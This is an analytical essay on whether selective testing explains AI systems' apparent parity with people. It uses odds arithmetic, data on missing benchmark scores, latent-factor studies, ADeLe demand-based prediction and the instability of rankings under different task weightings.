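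Because doctors and machines read the same text, the studies can establish who diagnoses better from written summaries, which is useful for a service that gives second opinions by post, but not who would do better in a clinic. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time from a summary and 90% after an examination and further tests, while the machine is right 80% of the time from the summary. The machine would lead by ten points in the study but trail by ten in the clinic if it still had only the summary. If it also received the new results, it might improve as much as the doctor or hardly at all, and only a trial that gives it those results can show which.

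The finding that doctors do better with a model's help is less open to these objections, provided that the doctors with and without help see similar patients under similar conditions. Hospitals also need to know whether a model helps their doctors. But the finding is evidence that the model improves doctors' work, which it can do without being as good as a doctor.

### Work that none of these samples covers

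All four kinds of evidence favour tasks with a clear beginning and end. GDPval's prompts contain everything a worker needs to know, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that machines can take over whole professions. Lee adds that in real workplaces one task often depends on another, and the goal may change during the work.

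Cost keeps many long tasks out of these comparisons. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could spare the weeks, and those who could would be an unusual group. The Olympiad problems and medical case descriptions avoid this expense because they take only hours or minutes. Forecasting questions can stay open for months, but each forecast is still a separate answer to a question someone else wrote.

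Comparisons leave out work that involves interacting with people because it is difficult to repeat under the same conditions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management, and GDPval leaves out communication between people. A tutor's success depends on the pupil, and two tutors cannot both teach the same pupil the same lesson for the first time. Employers have trouble judging such work even when people do it. Lee suggests that this is one reason nobody has good ways to measure machines on it, and expects the abilities testers can measure to diverge from the ones people care about.

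Machines are improving quickly at physical work, but comparisons with people are still scarce. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The ranking compares robot systems only with one another, so it does not show how far they are behind people.

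## How strong would selection have to be to explain the record?

Comparisons of people and machines leave out so much work that a sceptic can always argue that machines would do worse on the missing tasks. This argument is hard to assess without a number. If machines win most published comparisons only because of selection, wins must be much more likely than losses to be published, and simple arithmetic shows how much more likely.

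### Four times or sixteen times

Suppose, as an invented example, that machines do at least as well as people in 80 of 100 recorded comparisons. Call each of those 80 a win and each of the other 20 a loss. Let s be the true share of wins over the full set of tasks, w the chance that a win enters the record, and l the chance that a loss does. Dividing Bayes' rule for wins by Bayes' rule for losses removes P(recorded) and leaves a relation between odds:

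80/20 = s/(1 − s) × w/l

If the true share is 50%, the true odds are 1, so w/l must be 4. If the true share is 20%, the true odds are 1/4, so w/l must be 16. The last column of the table gives the number of losses that must be missing if every win entered the record. If some wins are missing too, the number is larger.

| True share of wins | True odds | How many times as likely a win is to be recorded | Missing losses, at least |
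|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 16 | 300 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 76 | 1,500 |

A sceptic can reach a factor of 16 through modest steps. If a win is twice as likely as a loss to pass each of four filters (somebody turns the task into a test, researchers adopt the test, a developer runs it, and the result is published), the combined factor is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Some filters work in the other direction, such as keeping only questions that models fail. If that filter halves the factor to 8, the true share in this example is 33%.

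The 80 wins and 20 losses fit every row of the table, so choosing between the rows requires evidence about recording rates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks and found only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%. These scores do not compare models with people, but they illustrate how the recording rate can limit the true share of wins. If 80% of them were wins over people, the recorded wins would make up 18.6% of all possible comparisons. A true share of 20% would then require machines to lose almost every unpublished comparison.

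Often a cell is empty because nobody ran the test, not because someone hid a failure. A tester could check for hidden failures by picking 100 empty cells at random, running those tests and seeing whether the scores are lower than expected from the published ones. It would also help to know who controls the record, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures for the share of scores that come from the models' own developers, about four in five in one passage and about half in another.

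Some records leave less room for selective reporting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested 4,576 openly available models and made every submitted model's results public and permanent. Kearns contrasts it with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where other researchers found that selective reporting of commercial models had distorted the comparisons. But permanent results only remove selection at the reporting stage, and someone still chose the leaderboard's six benchmarks.

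To measure the combined effect of all the filters, an auditor would have to sample tasks on which nobody has compared people and machines, then test both. If recorded tasks are a tiny part of all tasks, the auditor should see about 25 wins in a sample of 50 if the true share is 50%, and about ten if it is 20%. Chance would typically shift either count by only three or four, so even a sample this small could distinguish the two cases.

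### Can selection explain a rising score?

Task selection can make a first score high or low, but it cannot raise later scores on the same tasks. MMLU's questions were chosen before GPT-3 was tested on them, so how they were chosen cannot explain why GPT-4.1 later scored twice as high.

When a record grows by adding new tasks, the recorded odds of a win are w/l times the true odds, so if w/l stays constant, both odds grow by the same factor. Suppose the recorded share of wins rises from 20% to 80%, a 16-fold rise in the odds. If w/l is constant at 4, the true share has risen from about 6% to 50%, which is also a 16-fold rise in the odds. If machines had not improved at all, w/l would have had to grow 16-fold over the same period.

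The sceptic first answers that the filter does change. For example, developers may not publish comparisons until they begin to win them. This could explain part of the rise in a record that gains new comparisons over time, but not a rise on a fixed test.

The second answer is that developers train towards the tests. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how each new model on a benchmark builds on earlier ones, often reusing their code, settings and trained networks, so its developers have learned from many earlier scores on the same questions. In the theoretical worst case, someone who has seen the scores of i earlier models on a test with N questions can gain an undeserved advantage that grows with √(i/N). Four times as many earlier scores would double the possible advantage, and a test four times as long would halve it. The paper cites several studies, including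 one of Kaggle machine-learning competitions, that found much less of this overfitting than the theory allows.

Practice on a type of question is probably a bigger problem for language models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which every model practised a task by reinforcement learning before the test. Related benchmarks had ranked the models differently, but after the practice their rankings were much more alike. Some of the original differences between models therefore came from how familiar they were with the task. The experiment compares models with one another, so it does not show how much of the rise in scores over the years came from practice.

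Machines have also improved on new Olympiad problems and on forecasts of future events, where developers could not train them on the answers. Developers could still train them on similar problems, so the sceptic can concede these gains and argue that machines have improved mainly on the kinds of task they were trained for. Whether that is true depends on how strongly results on one kind of task correlate with results on others.

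### Common factors across benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of its published scores. They treated each score as a typical level for the model and benchmark, plus a correction from two factors weighted for that benchmark. When they repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. In a related test, adding a third factor made the predictions worse.

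They also looked at blocks of the table with no missing scores, where two factors explained 91 to 98% of the variation among models. Some of these blocks are very small. One covers 13 benchmarks but only six models. The differences among six models can have at most five dimensions, so it is less surprising that two dimensions explain almost all the variation.

The first factor is close to general capability, and published scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in eight benchmarks, where all 28 pairs were positively correlated, although it finds signs of growing specialization.

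If this pattern extends to tasks outside the record, a machine's results on chosen tasks help predict its results on the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a version of such prediction on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points, and with five it was 4.8. They count the known scores as errors of zero, which lowers the second figure more. They also chose the known scores at random. If a developer published only its five most flattering results, the predictions for its other results would be too high.

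Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found that a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, but that this factor was partly a stand-in for model size. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This bears on whether machines have a general intelligence like the one psychologists describe in people, but it matters less for selection, because results on chosen tasks are still informative if larger models are also better at the tasks nobody chose.

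Average scores can also hide differences between systems. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 16 AI systems on 5,896 tasks. One factor explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation on single tasks. Part of the drop is presumably noise, since one attempt at one task is a less reliable measure than an average over hundreds. The rest arises because two systems with the same benchmark scores can succeed at different tasks.

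A model's rank can also change between benchmarks and practical tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically moved six or seven places between a ranking on common-sense benchmarks and a ranking on the practical tasks that such benchmarks might be expected to predict.

The best sceptical reply is that all 133 benchmarks passed through the same filters. Zeng and Papailiopoulos need other models' scores on a benchmark to predict a model's score on it, so their method can fill gaps in the record but can't predict scores on a task on which nobody has tested any model. Their collection also has no scores for people. A factor that all machines share could rise steadily while machines remained far behind people on every task outside the collection.

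### Predicting success from the demands of a task

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") does not need earlier scores on the same task. It uses the ratings of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge that Romero and colleagues later tied to the world's population. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They ran 15 language models on them and, for each model, trained a program to predict success from the ratings. Each program can then predict its model's success on any new question that somebody can rate.

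One of their examples shows why the ratings help. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, though their makers describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning, while the hard OlymMATH problems are around level 4 or 5. The model's ability was about 4.5, meaning it would be expected to solve half of the problems at that level.

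Zhou and colleagues measured the program's accuracy in two ways. The first is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

| What the program had to predict | Right and wrong answers told apart | Calibration error |
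|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 points |

These are averages that give more weight to the stronger models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the program still puts the two questions in the right order three times out of four. Someone who knew only a model's average score would do no better than guessing. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

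Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, add that the loss of accuracy on new benchmarks was mostly among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The figures for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers suggest that the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few very hard questions. A sceptic would make much the same criticism of the whole record. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is far behind current systems, so it is uncertain how accurate the method is for today's models.

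The method avoided a result near 0.5 on new benchmarks, which would have been a clear failure, but calibration matters more for the selection claim. Suppose the program predicts a 60% success rate on a set of ordinary office tasks and the machine achieves 30%. The program might still rank the easy tasks above the hard ones almost perfectly, but anyone who relied on it would think the machine succeeds twice as often as it does. Similar overestimates on several sets of unselected tasks would be good evidence that the recorded tasks misrepresent the others.

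The published tests cannot rule out such an error, because even the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues left out consisted of text questions with answers that somebody could mark. The ratings do not yet cover robotics or navigation. A harder test would be to draw a few hundred tasks from the logs of ordinary workplaces and publish the predictions before any model attempts them.

ADeLe also predicts only whether a machine will succeed, not whether it will do better than a person. Romero and colleagues argue that one scale could work for both people and machines, because they tend to make errors on the same questions when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. Their example is research on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, which are very different from most paid work.

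### Biased relative to what?

All these arguments assume a full set of tasks, which the record may or may not represent accurately. The true share s is undefined until someone specifies which tasks belong to that set and how to count them.

How strong selection must be to explain the record depends on how tasks are divided. Suppose a list has ten kinds of task, and machines do at least as well as people (a win) on four of them, so the true share of wins is 40%. Dividing one of those four, say arithmetic, into 91 separate tasks makes 100 tasks in total and raises the share to 94%. Dividing one of the other six instead, say caring for children, into 91 tasks lowers the share to 4%. The abilities of people and machines are the same in all three cases. If the record shows 80% wins, a win must be six times as likely as a loss to be recorded on the first list and 96 times as likely on the third.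 On the second list, a loss must be about four times as likely as a win to be recorded.

*The Benchmark Lottery* showed how much such choices matter when researchers rank machines. Dehghani and colleagues used the scores of about 55 models on the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the sets differed in the order of the top three. Across 46 Atari video games, the ranking of seven systems on a single game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with their overall ranking.

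Researchers usually express Atari scores relative to human scores. A few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the average over all the games because machines score hundreds of times as much as people in them, or more. Many researchers therefore report the median game instead. Both summaries are reasonable, but they can give quite different impressions of how machines compare with people.

Later work has found the same weakness, mostly among closely matched models. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that the top model in a ranking based on six benchmarks changed in 38% of 10,000 trials with random benchmark weights, and that 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model changed in only 12% of trials. Removing one benchmark dropped the leader to fourth place but left nine of the top ten models in the top ten. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*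 (2026) compares 13 models on safety tests and finds that the highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places while those in the middle moved around.

Selection often has a modest effect on scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that different ways of sampling questions changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. A change of that size could easily create or remove a crossing point when a model and the human baseline are two points apart, but it could not turn a machine that fails most tasks into one that passes most of them. However, the study only reweighted tasks that were already in benchmarks, and adding a kind of work that no benchmark includes could have a much larger effect.

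Using more varied benchmarks makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that spreading the same number of tasks over nine AI agent benchmarks instead of one raises the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This reduces the effect of differences among the nine benchmarks, but it doesn't account for work that is missing from all of them.

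One proposed way around the missing list is to describe abilities instead of tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the number of tasks keeps growing but the tasks overlap, so a moderate number of basic abilities may be enough to describe them. This would make it easier to say what a new task requires, but it would not settle how much weight each ability deserves.

Because there is no settled list of tasks, the true share has no definite value, and a sceptic cannot say how far the record is from it. This weakens the claim that the record is biased in general, and it weakens claims of general parity just as much. Someone who says that machines now equal people "overall" has also chosen a list and a set of weights, usually by accepting whatever the benchmarks contain.

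Even without a complete list, the sceptic can make a strong case by showing that the record is too favourable to machines on every list a reasonable person might propose. A defender of parity can try to show the reverse. The random weights in *BenchScope* suggest a method. Researchers could agree on the kinds of work to include, test people and machines on a sample of each, and then draw thousands of weightings. If machines came out ahead under nearly all of them, the sceptic would have to name a kind of work missing from the list. If the winner kept changing with the weighting, it would be fair to conclude that neither people nor machines were ahead in general.
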